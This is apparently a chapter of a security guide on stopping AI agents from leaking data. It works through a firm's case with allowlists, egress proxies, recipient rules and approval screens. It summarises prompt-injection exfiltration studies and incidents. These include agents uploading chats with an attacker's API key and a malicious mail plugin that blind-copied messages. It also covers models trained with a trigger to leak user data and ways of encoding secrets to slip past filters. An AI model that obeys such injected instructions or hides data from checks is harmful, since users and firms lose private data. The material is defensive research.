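Lockdown Mode does not apply to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex's settings screen lets the user switch on internet access, list the domains the agent may reach and choose which HTTP methods (types of request) it may use. Barring the methods that submit data would stop Codex from filling in many forms, but private data could still leave in the address of an ordinary page request, so the list of domains matters more. A public index of exact addresses would probably suit Codex badly, because programs build many addresses themselves, for instance to download a particular version of a library.

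### Exact address or trusted site

Codex's settings depend on whether a site is trusted, while ChatGPT's usual rule depends on whether the exact address is already public. OpenAI gives two reasons for preferring the exact address. A trusted site may redirect visitors to another site, so checking only the first domain can miss the final destination. A short list of trusted sites also blocks much of the web that people ordinarily use, causing frequent false alarms.

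The history of ChatGPT's own checks supports the first reason, because their weak points were the exceptions for large, familiar companies. In early 2023, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that data could be stolen through automatically loaded images, and that December OpenAI added its first check on addresses. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* found that the check accepted any page on openai.com and any subdomain of google.com (a named part of the site, such as "maps" in maps.google.com). Imperva warned that a redirect on one of those domains could defeat the check. Researchers at the security company Tenable later noticed that addresses on bing.com always passed, and they got around the check to reach any website.

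An exact-address rule has no such exceptions to exploit, provided the software checks every address in a chain of redirects. It also limits what the model can send more than a list of permitted domains does, because a permitted domain lets the model write anything after the domain name, up to thousands of characters. An attacker may then get that text through a site that lets anyone post to it or read its statistics. Willison regards a list of permitted domains as a much stronger control than Anthropic's rule about where an address came from, provided that nobody can use any of the listed domains to get data out, which he calls "a tricky proposition".

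The exact-address rule is weaker than a well-chosen list of sites in one respect. It admits every public website, including the attacker's, so he can always receive data from the agent. The list shuts him out, however many pages he has prepared. OpenAI's choice of the exact-address rule makes sense for a chatbot, because no list could cover every page its hundreds of millions of users might ask about. A firm whose agent needs only five known sites would do better with the list, and better still if it also limits the agent to exact addresses on those sites.

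Halden falls between these cases. Its assistant has to find foundries that nobody at the firm has heard of, so a fixed list of sites would not work, but the secret is short enough to leak in one fetch even under the index rule. Halden can split the work between two assistants. The first, which has not seen the contract or the plan, looks for foundries with live browsing under the index rule, so it can reveal only its instructions. The second, which knows about the plan, works from stored copies of the pages that the first one found.

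Using stored copies also keeps Corrigan from noticing a visit to its page on early termination. A live fetch of that page could pass every other rule in the table, because the page is public, probably appears in any index and belongs to a supplier that Halden would trust. If a vendor's servers make the request, Corrigan's log shows the vendor's name instead of Halden's, but Corrigan might still guess that Halden was behind it, because few of its customers may have a contract that ends in June.

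## Fixed endpoints and proxies

The exchange-rate lookup needs to reach only one site, while a page fetch needs a rule that covers many. Halden can limit the lookup to a fixed endpoint, the exact address where the rate service accepts requests, and refuse everything else. The rule has to run outside the tool server, because a hostile or faulty server could ignore a rule inside it. It usually runs in a proxy, a program that all of a tool's requests pass through and that can check, change or refuse them.

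### Making the proxy the only way out

Anthropic describes how to build this in its security guide for Claude Code, its coding agent. Halden would put the tool server in a container, a closed-off environment on an ordinary computer, and switch off the container's network. Data could then leave only through a socket, a local connection between programs, that leads to a proxy on the host computer.

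Inside such a container, a tool cannot even look up a site's name. Computers find a website by asking the Domain Name System (DNS) for its numeric address, and the request usually reaches a server that the name's owner controls. An attacker who owned a domain could have a tool look up a made-up name under that domain beginning with "corrigan" and read the word in the server's records, even if no page loaded. Halden's proxy does the lookups itself, and only for names on its list.

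A weaker arrangement leaves the network on and relies on a setting that tells programs to use the proxy. Some programs ignore that setting and connect directly. With the network off, those programs fail, which is inconvenient but leaks no data.

A network rule can also spare the user some decisions. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox that denies network access by default and limits file changes to the user's workspace, and the number of prompts fell by 84 percent.

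### One exchange-rate lookup

Suppose the buyer wants to see a Polish foundry's quotation in euros.

1. The assistant calls the lookup with the codes EUR and PLN, and the tool server passes them through the socket.
2. The proxy checks that both codes are among the 30 currencies the service covers and that they differ. It refuses a call with any extra field, such as a date.
3. It writes a new request containing the two codes in capitals, in a fixed order. The method is GET, which asks for data, and the path is the service's page for current rates.
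4. It looks up the service's numeric address, opens an encrypted connection and adds Halden's account key.
5. If the service replies with a redirect, the proxy refuses to follow it.
6. It checks that the answer is a short number, records the exchange in a log and returns the number to the tool server.

Step 3 matters because a proxy that only checked and forwarded what the tool server sent could let through data hidden in the request. The choice of capital or small letters in two three-letter codes can encode 6 bits, and the order of the two fields can encode another. This would raise the lookup's capacity from 9.76 to 16.76 bits per call, so a 128-bit key would need 8 calls instead of 14. A spare header, one of the labelled lines that accompany a web request, could carry the whole key in one call.

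The buyer loses very little. If the service moves its rates page, lookups will fail until someone updates the rule. The rate service still learns that Halden is interested in the zloty, and when.

The same proxy can restrict the search tool to the search company's endpoint and conveniently remove private details from queries. The size check matters more for search, because the proxy has to pass on words that the model chose. A cap of 60 characters still allows 360 bits at six bits per character, enough for two keys.

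### Keys and encrypted requests

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. If the tool server encrypts its own request, the proxy can read the site's name but not the method, path or text. Anthropic warns that its sandbox software works this way by default and relies on the site name that the program supplies. A program could supply a permitted name, then request a different site at the same hosting company inside the encrypted connection, which is called domain fronting.

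To check more than the name, the proxy has to handle the encryption. One option is for the tool server to trust a certificate that the proxy issues, so that the proxy can decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again. This works with almost any web service, but Halden would have to manage the certificates. For the rate lookup, it is simpler for the tool server to send plain text over the local socket and for the proxy to do all the encryption, as in the steps above.

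The proxy also keeps the account key away from the tool. Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar design for its sandboxes, in which a proxy on the host overwrites the login header of each request with the real key. The sandbox holds only a placeholder, so an attacker who takes over the tool server cannot steal the key from it. The attacker can still use the key through the proxy, within the limits the proxy enforces.

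### Silent Egress

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared a list of permitted sites with instructions telling the model to be careful. The agent ran on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model from 2024, and its task was always to summarise a web page. The software loaded the page automatically, and the page contained an attacker's instructions to send a secret from the model's context to the attacker's server.

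The researchers hid the text in the page's title, description, body or links, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and had the model send the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, and a request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1 percent). No request reached it in 120 control runs with harmless pages. An auditor who read only the agent's final answers would have missed 95 percent of the successful attacks, because those answers looked harmless.

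They then tested defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each defence.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| System prompt telling the model to treat web content as data | 66.7% |
| Markers around outside text, labelling it untrusted | 100% |
| Both | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 0% |

The two best prompt defences differ by only three runs, 20 against 17, so the markers may have added nothing. With the list in place, the model still tried to contact the attacker in every run, but the software blocked it each time, so the protection did not depend on the model resisting the instruction.

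The zero is weak evidence about harder cases. The attacker's domain, evil-collector.net, was not on the list of four names, so the test mainly confirmed that the software compared names correctly. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might use a compromised site on the list or a redirect from one.

The 56.7 percent figure is also a poor guide to current models. The researchers tested only one model, a weak one, with minimal instructions and the secret directly in its context. They suggest that stronger models might follow injected instructions more faithfully. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in an outside benchmark succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

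The network rule is still useful with a strong model. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt included ordinary setup steps and an instruction to send login keys to an outside address, which Claude followed in 24 of 25 trials. Because the instruction came from the user, Claude had no reason to find it odd. A network rule would have blocked the transfer regardless of who wrote the instruction.

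### Filters that look for secrets

Lan and colleagues also tried filters that inspect the text of each request. One refused addresses containing words such as "password" or "api_key". Another refused any value longer than ten characters whose Shannon entropy, a measure of randomness, was above 4 bits per character. No request reached the attacker with either filter on, but these results are hard to believe.

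The model tried to send the secret in every run without a defence, in 23.3 percent of runs with the keyword filter, and in none with the randomness filter. A filter that acts after the model has written its request should not change how often the model tries. The researchers suggest that the model avoids random-looking values under monitoring, but their description of the filter includes no way for the model to know it was there.

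The randomness filter is also weak against short strings. A string of n characters can score at most log2(n) bits per character, so no string of 16 characters or fewer can exceed the threshold of 4. The paper's example key, SECRET_API_KEY_12345, has 20 characters but scores only 3.85 because some of them repeat, so the filter would let it through whole.

A third filter, labelled redirect detection, blocked numeric addresses, certain domain endings and paths containing words such as "collect" and "steal". It also stopped every request, but the attack addresses in the paper contain "collect", and an attacker can rename the page in seconds.

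Splitting the secret is designed to get around the keyword and randomness filters. In the paper's example, the model sends the key four characters at a time, and pieces such as "SECR" and "ET_A" contain no forbidden word and are too short for the randomness check. The small model often lost track of the extra steps. At least one request got out in 185 of the 240 runs with a split secret, compared with 238 of 240 when it was sent whole. Lan and colleagues never ran the split version against the filters, so their claim that it bypasses them is untested, though their reasoning is sound for these two filters.

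The paper's figures for how much the split attack reveals contain an error. It reports that sensitive data appeared in the first request in 26.3 percent of split runs, but within the first three requests in only 15.8 percent. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because the paper counts a run if any of the first k requests contains a sensitive fragment. The headline claim that splitting cuts first-request leakage by 73 percent comes from the same table, so auditors should not rely on it. The 88.1 percent comes from a separate count of requests that arrived at the attacker's server.

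A filter would have to examine all the requests in a session together to catch data split across them. Lan and colleagues recommend this, along with a limit on how many requests an agent may send. Data hidden in an agreed code would still get past the filter, as it gets past query cleaning. The exchange-rate proxy doesn't need such a filter because it passes on only two currency codes from a list.

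### One endpoint, many readers

A tool that can reach only one site can still send data to a stranger who has an account there. Claude's code sandbox, where the model runs programs it writes, had this flaw. By default, the sandbox could reach a short list of domains, mostly for downloading software packages, but the list also included Anthropic's API, which lets any customer upload files to an account.

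Rehberger demonstrated the problem in *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red in October 2025. Hidden instructions in a document made Claude copy the user's last conversation into a file and upload it with the attacker's account key, so the file arrived in the attacker's account. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, or about 240 million bits, which is about 20,000 times the capacity of the 2,000-character address in Halden's calculation.

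The design error was to check where a request was going but not whose account it used. The key in the request determined who could read the file, and that key came from the attacker's text. The tool therefore belonged in the same class as email, even though it appeared to have a fixed reader.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, and five days later said that it should not have done so. In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same route still worked, this time in Cowork, an agent for general office work that Anthropic had released two days earlier. The instructions were in tiny white type in a Word document, and no step required the user's approval. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but the larger Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records in a second test.

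*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes the same upload route in an ordinary Claude chat with default settings. Luz also found an open redirect on claude.com, a page that forwarded visitors to any address written in the link. Google checks the site name in an advertisement, so an attacker could use the redirect to buy an ad that showed a claude.com address but sent people to a chat with hidden instructions already filled in. An open redirect on a domain that an agent is allowed to contact can also carry data out, as Imperva warned about ChatGPT's early check on addresses.

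Anthropic now describes a list of permitted domains as a "capability grant", because each entry gives the agent every function the domain offers. Rehberger suspects that other domains on the default list allow similar thefts. For each domain on such a list, an auditor should check whether an outsider can open an account, publish something or make the site contact other addresses.

### Tying requests to the user's own account

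Rehberger proposed letting the sandbox contact only the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's fix in Cowork does this with a proxy inside the virtual machine where Claude runs its code. The proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the login token issued to that machine for the session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch pages, presumably because those fetches would leave from Anthropic's network and bypass the proxy.

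Anthropic could not easily run the check on its own servers, since a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer. Anthropic notes that the filtering proxy it had written itself failed, while the standard isolation software around it held. Halden would do better to configure an established proxy program than to write its own.

Anthropic's account covers Cowork. Luz reported in March 2026 that, in the ordinary chat, Anthropic had fixed the hidden-prompt flaw and was still working on the upload route and the redirect.

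Halden's exchange-rate proxy already has this protection, because step 4 uses Halden's key whatever the tool server sends. Without it, a hostile tool server could make lookups with the attacker's key. If the rate service shows customers their past lookups, the attacker could then read a coded message in his own account history.

Tying requests to the user's account does not prevent leaks if that account can publish. The GitHub server that Willison criticised could expose private code in a public pull request while using the owner's access. For a service like that, Halden's proxy would also have to restrict the request method and path, so that the tool could read the firm's files but not post anything.

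### When a list of sites is impractical

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, argue that lists of permitted domains are impractical for general retrieval, because a tool that draws on many sources loses most of its value if it can reach only a few. To study the risk from tampered models, they trained open models to behave normally until a question contained certain ordinary words, and then to read the user's stored details and send them to an attacker's server in what looked like a search. In every configuration, the models did this in more than 94 percent of tests that included those words.

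Filtering the returned text did not help. The private data had already left in the request, and when the attacker's server returned only relevant information, its replies passed the filters at least 98.8 percent of the time. Telling such a model to be careful would probably be useless too, since its makers trained it to leak.

Despite their objection, Zhang and Pei recommend lists of vetted hosts for search and web tools, with limits on how much each tool may send. They also recommend requiring special permission for any single agent run that can both read private memory and contact an arbitrary address. They did not test any of these measures.

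Their objection is right about Halden's page fetches, for which rules on exact addresses work better. It does not apply to the rate lookup, and it hardly applies to search, because one search company's endpoint gives access to an index of much of the web. If all Halden's tools shared one list, the objection would apply to all of them, since the list would have to be wide enough for the page fetch. Halden should therefore give each tool its own list, so that the rate lookup can reach only the rate service.

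### Relays that hide who is asking

Unlike Halden's proxy, which reads each request to check it, an anonymising relay passes on requests it cannot read, so that the receiving service cannot tell who sent them. *Oblivious HTTP*, an Internet standard by Thomson and Wood, defines one such scheme and mentions search queries as a possible use.

Halden's software encrypts the query so that only a gateway, which the search company would normally run, can read it. It sends the query to a relay at a different company. The relay forwards it to the gateway, which decrypts it, gets the results, encrypts them and sends them back through the relay. The scheme fails if one company runs both the relay and the gateway, because that company could match senders to queries.

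| Party | Does it learn that Halden is asking? | Does it learn what Halden asks? |
|---|---|---|
| Halden's staff who run the checking proxy | Yes | Yes |
| Search company, reached through the checking proxy alone | Yes, from the account key or network address | Yes |
| Relay operator | Yes | No, only which search company it is for and the size and time of each request |
| Search company, reached through a relay | Not unless the text or an account key gives it away | Yes |
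| Someone watching Halden's connection to the relay | Yes | No, only sizes and times |

The relay can block a request but cannot clean it or check it for secrets. Halden would need both intermediaries, with the checking proxy first, because nobody can inspect a query after encryption. If the assistant did the encrypting, the checking proxy could not read the query.

The search company also couldn't tell from the connection that three queries came from the same sender, which weakens the mosaic effect. But similar wording or an account key can still link them. Timing can help an observer match requests entering the relay to those leaving it, especially if the relay has few other customers. Thomson and Wood suggest padding and delays, but each delay makes the buyer wait longer.

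Every query needs at least two ordinary web requests, and both the relay's operator and the search company must support the scheme. A relay would do little for the rate lookup, because the service identifies Halden by its account key. For search, a relay would keep Halden's name out of the search company's logs, but a query about the valve housing could still identify Halden.

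## Narrowing email, messages and web forms

Halden's proxy can check an exchange-rate lookup against a list because only 870 currency pairs exist. It cannot do that for email, chat messages, public posts or most web forms, where the model chooses both the recipients and the text.

The text of a message is hard to narrow because the recipient needs the details. Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to request quotes for the valve housing from five foundries it has found. A foundry cannot price the job without a drawing, the grade of iron, the yearly quantity and a date for the first delivery. Coming from Halden, those details suggest that it is looking for another supplier, but a vaguer request would get rough prices or none.

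Restricting who receives a message is easier than restricting what it says. The buyer usually knows who should get it, and an attacker gains nothing from controlling the wording of an email they never receive.

### Who may receive a message

A recipient rule has to cover every field that can add a reader, including Cc, Bcc and Reply-To. It also has to cover tools that send email as a side effect, such as a calendar tool that emails everyone it invites. Halden can enforce the rule in its proxy, where the model cannot change it.

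The strictest rule allows messages only to Halden's own staff. The assistant could then send the buyer a summary of the quotes but could not request quotes from suppliers.

Allowing the assistant to write only to existing contacts would not work for Halden. The address book includes Corrigan but not the new foundries, so the rule would wrongly allow messages to Corrigan and block messages to the foundries. The list also needs protection, because an attacker can get onto it if the assistant can add contacts or if the mail program adds everyone who writes in.

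A third rule lets the assistant reply only to people in the thread it is answering. This works well when a foundry writes back to ask about tolerances. But anyone can start a thread by emailing Halden, so a stranger who hides instructions in a message would be allowed to receive the answer. Halden should apply the rule only to threads that the buyer started, and only to the addresses she put on them, because a correspondent can add other people when replying.

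The rule that best suits the request for quotes is to accept only recipients the buyer enters herself. She puts the five addresses in a separate box, and ordinary software reads them without involving the model. The separate box avoids a problem with Anthropic's fetch tool, which treats a web address in a stranger's email as the user's own if the user pastes in the email. The buyer will probably still get the email addresses from pages the assistant found, and one of those could belong to a fake foundry.

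| Who may receive mail | Request to five new foundries | Reply to a foundry's question | Outsiders who could still receive the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden's staff | Blocked | Blocked | Nobody directly |
| Existing contacts | Blocked | Blocked until someone adds the foundry | Any contact, including Corrigan |
| People in the thread | Blocked | Works | Anyone who has written to Halden |
| Addresses the buyer enters | Works | Works | The foundries she names, and anyone posing as one |

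Permitted recipients may also ask for information they should not have. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) gave one simulated agent another's private information and had a third try to get it by email or chat. A language model then rewrote the attacker's and the defender's instructions in turn. Runs scored from 0, if nothing leaked, to 100 percent, if the defender gave everything away in its first action. The average score rose from 3.4 to 76.0 percent after the first round of improved attacks, fell to 2.5 after the defence improved, rose to 42.2 and fell again to 7.1. The successful attacks used impersonation and forged consent, and the best defences made the agent verify identities strictly. The main tests used a small 2025 model, but the swings suggest that a good score against known attacks is a poor guide to how an agent will handle new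 ones.

A foundry's salesman could write that the buyer's colleague had already agreed to tell him who currently makes the part. A rule limiting who can receive email would not stop the reply, because he is an approved recipient. Halden can avoid the problem by giving the correspondence to an assistant that has the specification and delivery date but was never given Corrigan's contract.

### What a message may contain

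Halden can have its own software write the request from a template. If the assistant picks one of 40 parts, one of six quantity ranges and one of 12 delivery months, it has 40 × 6 × 12 = 2,880 options, or 11.49 bits, compared with 12,000 bits for 2,000 characters of free text. Those choices could still encode the name of one of 30 suppliers, which takes 4.91 bits, but a foundry would have to know the code to read it. If the buyer fills in the fields herself, the assistant chooses nothing in the text. This is Lampson's masking, which was impractical for search but is reasonable for a form letter. The drawback is that the buyer has to answer any question from a foundry that the template does not cover.

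An agent limited to sending email from templates can undo that restriction if it can also edit the templates. Postmark, an email delivery service, offers an MCP server with one tool that sends free text, one that sends from a template and one that edits templates. Halden would enable only the tool that sends from a template, and would still have to check what each template field accepts.

Attachments need a separate rule because a one-megabyte file holds 8 million bits and few people inspect every part of it. The drawing of the valve housing, for example, may have Corrigan's name in its title block. Halden's software could use the part number to attach an approved drawing from a folder that the assistant cannot write to, but somebody would first have to remove details like that name from the drawings.

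Links and remote images can send data to people the recipient rule doesn't cover, because their web addresses can carry text to whoever owns the site. Even an email from the assistant to the buyer could reveal Corrigan's name to an attacker if the buyer's mail program loads images automatically. Halden can send plain text and strip out web addresses, but its emails would then lose the logo and any link to a larger drawing.

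### Drafts and delays

The assistant can also save a draft and leave the buyer to send it. If its mail account has no permission to send, nothing leaves until she acts, even if an attacker controls what the assistant writes. This holds only if outsiders can't open the drafts folder and the drafts are plain text, since a remote image could load when she opens a draft. Five requests for quotes would take her a few minutes to review, but she would probably check each one less carefully if there were fifty.

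With delayed sending, each message waits in Halden's own queue for, say, an hour, and goes out unless the buyer cancels it. An hour hardly matters for a request for quotes, though it would slow a conversation with a foundry. The delay helps only if somebody checks the queue. Once the foundry's mail server has the message, Halden can ask for its deletion but cannot enforce it, so a recall feature is useful only before delivery.

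### A plugin that copied every message

All these rules fail if the program that sends the message can add a recipient after they are applied. Such a program targeted Postmark's customers in September 2025. Postmark kept an MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to the security company Koi, a developer took that code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. His first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied him on every email the users' agents sent.

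OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, confirms the method and the version. Postmark said that it had no part in the package and that its services remained secure. The scale is uncertain because Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day rests on a guess that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to September 15 and reports 1,643 total downloads.

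The plugin sent the copies through Postmark's legitimate service, on the user's own account, as part of a request the user wanted. Limiting the plugin to that service would not have stopped them, nor would tying its requests to the user's account, as Anthropic did in Cowork. A confirmation dialog showing the model's tool call would have looked normal, because the model named only the proper recipient and the plugin added the other one later.

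Building the message outside the plugin would have stopped the theft. Halden's proxy could take the approved recipient, subject and text, write a new request with no copy fields, and add the account key itself, much as it does for the exchange-rate lookup. The new request would leave out anything the plugin had added. Halden could then remove the plugin, but it would lose any feature that the proxy did not rebuild and would have to update this code whenever the mail service changed its interface.

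The case also shows that an audit of one version doesn't establish that later versions are safe, since an auditor who read version 1.0.15 would have found nothing malicious. Approval should therefore apply to one version, with automatic updates off. The package's author deleted it from npm when Koi contacted him, but the installed copies kept running.

Postmark's official server now labels real sends so that an agent's software can ask the user first. It can also restrict webhooks, which are standing instructions to report events to a web address, to a list of permitted domains, but Postmark describes no such list for email recipients. By default, the server's logs show only the first and last characters of each email address, which protects recipients' privacy but makes an unexpected copy harder to spot. An auditor would therefore want a full record inside Halden's boundary.

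### What the approver needs to see

OpenAI's Safe Url check on ChatGPT's requests sometimes shows the user the information that would be sent and asks her to confirm. Showing the exact data is better than showing a tool's name, but it may not be enough.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send her auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains the rows she wanted to withhold.

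They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Inputs, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
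| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better screens helped, but people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best one. It is uncertain whether the last screen is better than the full log, because the estimated difference ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Unsafe requests were also far more common than they would be at Halden, where a buyer might see one a year and have little reason to expect it.

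For the request for quotes, the buyer's screen should show every recipient, the full text and the attachments as the proxy will send them. It should also show where the sensitive details came from, for example that the delivery date comes from Corrigan's contract. Software that labels data and tracks it from file to message can supply this information, so that the buyer does not depend on the agent's account. If anything changes after she approves, the proxy should ask for approval again.

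### How often people approve without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Most of the evidence concerns coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but this proves little alone because most of the commands are probably safe. In a controlled test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

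The testers behind these figures were not protecting their own code, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Willison agrees that it is better than constant confirmation but points out that it still lets through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

People without software backgrounds also approve things they did not ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, or 32.4 percent excluding a harmless-looking phone call to the airport. Seven of the 34 people in this group let the agent announce publicly that they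 were travelling.

A second group of 35 people wrote standing rules first. For sending or publishing information, 31 of them chose to have the agent ask each time. When it asked those 31 about the public announcement, 15 said yes. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because Yan recruited some of the second group later, without random assignment. Still, writing a rule that required the agent to ask did not make people more careful when it asked.

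People can also miss an attack when they work alongside the agent. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with compromised agents, including a mail agent that a malicious email had taken over. They report that 8.6 percent of participants perceived the attacks and 2.7 percent correctly identified them. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and take little effort to check.

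Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect of the command clear.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests. Email allows a third option, because software can check a recipient against a list without asking anyone or consulting a model. The buyer could approve the five addresses, the template and the drawing once for the whole round of quotes, and the proxy could then refuse anything else. Anthropic's data gives some support for asking about plans rather than single steps, since its users reject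 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. These users may only want a different approach, but the rejections suggest that people read plans.

### Forms that ask for too much

With a web form, the website's owner decides what the message should contain. Suppose one of the foundries takes requests only through a web form that asks for the current supplier, the current price and the reason for changing. A person would probably leave those fields blank, but the assistant could fill in all three from Corrigan's contract.

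*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when a form asks for something the user has not supplied. The study used local websites with invented data for a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. The user gave the agent a summary that lacked one required detail. The agent could also access more sensitive records. The form split its questions over several pages and suggested that extra information might reduce follow-up, but it contained no hidden instructions.

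Across three agent programs running models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the average unauthorized disclosure was about 37 percent. This figure averages two scores from the runs that completed the task, so it is not the percentage of forms that leaked information. One score measures how much sensitive information about the user the agent submitted, and the other measures the share of other people's details, such as a traveling companion's, that it submitted. Agents completed more than half of their runs, and completed more than half without any unauthorized disclosure, in only 6 of the 64 combinations of model, program and task.

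Models often disclosed more when the summary lacked a detail they needed. In the product return, Claude Haiku 4.5's disclosure score for the user's own information was 0 percent with a complete summary and 58.1 percent with one detail missing. But in the travel task, several models disclosed more with a full summary, apparently because the form's suggestions influenced them more. In the job application, three models made up an email address instead of looking for one, which leaked nothing but failed the task.

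Strict written instructions about which sources to use and which fields to leave blank raised the share of runs that succeeded without a disclosure from 10.3 to 23.3 percent. Overall task success fell to 29.8 percent, from a starting point that the paper gives as 52.8 percent in one place and 41.1 percent in another. The paper's introduction also reports that disclosure persisted in 77 percent of completed tasks under these instructions, but the averages imply only about 22 percent, because 29.8 percent of runs succeeded and 23.3 percent succeeded without a disclosure.

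Checking the form just before submission worked better. A separate model compared each field with the user's summary and cleared any optional field whose content did not come from that summary. In tests with three models, the score for the user's own information fell from 32.4 to 1.2 percent and the score for other people's from 43.9 to 1.4 percent, while task success stayed at 65.0 percent. The check never cleared required fields, so GPT 5.4 still leaked some details by writing them into one. A hostile site could probably exploit this by marking the sensitive question as required. A page's scripts can also read a field as soon as the agent fills it in, so Halden should run the check before the agent types anything.

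Cheong and colleagues argue that a person's approval at the end comes too late, because by then the agent has already read the sensitive records and the user sees a form that looks finished. They recommend asking before the agent opens a new source. Asking earlier need not slow the user down. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment with 48 participants, people finished tasks 13.54 percent faster when they confirmed steps along the way instead of only at the end, and 81 percent preferred it. The experiment measured efficiency rather than security.

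For the foundry's form, Halden can give the assistant a sheet of approved answers and no access to the contract store. If the form requires something that isn't on the sheet, the assistant stops and asks the buyer. Each unexpected question therefore interrupts them. The restriction works even if the form contains hidden instructions, because the assistant has no secret in its context to send.

### Whether an attacker could see the effect

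In its risk tiers for Lockdown Mode, OpenAI rates a trusted app's write actions by whether a malicious actor could see the effect. A private draft passes this test, but a public post fails even if its text is harmless.

Two of Halden's cases show the limits of this test. A company that trusted postmark-mcp could have restricted it to internal mail, concluded that only colleagues would see the messages, and still leaked all of them to the developer. The test therefore depends on knowing what the app really sends. A request for quotes fails the test because its purpose is to reach outsiders Halden has not yet dealt with, so the test would forbid the task if applied strictly.

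For such tasks, OpenAI's separate advice on prompt injection is more useful. OpenAI suggests asking what controls would apply to a human employee in the same position, and compares an agent to a support worker who may issue refunds only up to a limit set by software. A new purchasing employee at Halden might have to use the standard request form and write only to foundries the buyer had approved, and might not be told about Corrigan. The assistant can work under the same restrictions, and the proxy can enforce the first two.

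## Ordering and batching outward calls

Besides using templates and address lists to limit what a call can carry, Halden can control when its assistant makes each call. If the assistant finishes its web searches before it opens Corrigan's contract, the search company learns nothing from the contract, however freely the assistant words its queries.

### Public research first

OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers who build on its research models, recommends splitting a task that involves sensitive data into two runs. In the first, the model can search the web without access to private data, and in the second it can read that data without web access. The guide also tells developers to turn off approval prompts for the tool servers these models use, which means nobody can stop a bad call to one of those servers partway through a run.

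A page with hidden instructions can still steer the model during the first run, but the model has no private data to send. The hidden text may survive in the saved findings and distort the second run's answer, but the model has no web tool in that run. The answer can still leak private data if it contains a link with that data in the address. OpenAI therefore advises developers to screen links before anyone opens them.

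Meta describes a similar arrangement within a single session. The agent starts with internet access and makes a "one-way switch" that disables communication when it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because anything the agent writes afterwards may draw on private data. To search again, Halden would have to start a new session with an empty context and prevent the assistant from reading notes it saved in an earlier private stage.

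The buyer's request can also spoil the arrangement. If she asks the assistant to "find a replacement for Corrigan", the secret is in its context before it searches. She has to ask for something that reveals less, such as a list of foundries that cast ductile iron pump parts.

This ordering rules out tasks in which a query depends on a private document. Suppose the buyer wants to know whether the late-delivery penalty in Corrigan's contract is unusual. The assistant can collect general material on such penalties first and compare it with the contract later. But if the contract cites an obscure technical standard, the assistant cannot then look it up. Many of the question chains in MosaicLeaks depend on private documents in this way. The buyer could start a new public run with the standard's number in her request, after deciding for herself what that number might reveal.

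### Fixing the queries before reading anything untrusted

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern called plan-then-execute, in which the model writes a complete list of tool calls from the user's request. Ordinary software then runs the list, and tool outputs cannot add calls to it.

Halden could apply this to searches by having the assistant write every query in full before it reads any web page. Nothing an attacker has published can then change the queries, and they reveal nothing the assistant reads later. This holds only if the software runs every query regardless of the results, since skipping one after a surprising result would reveal something about that result.

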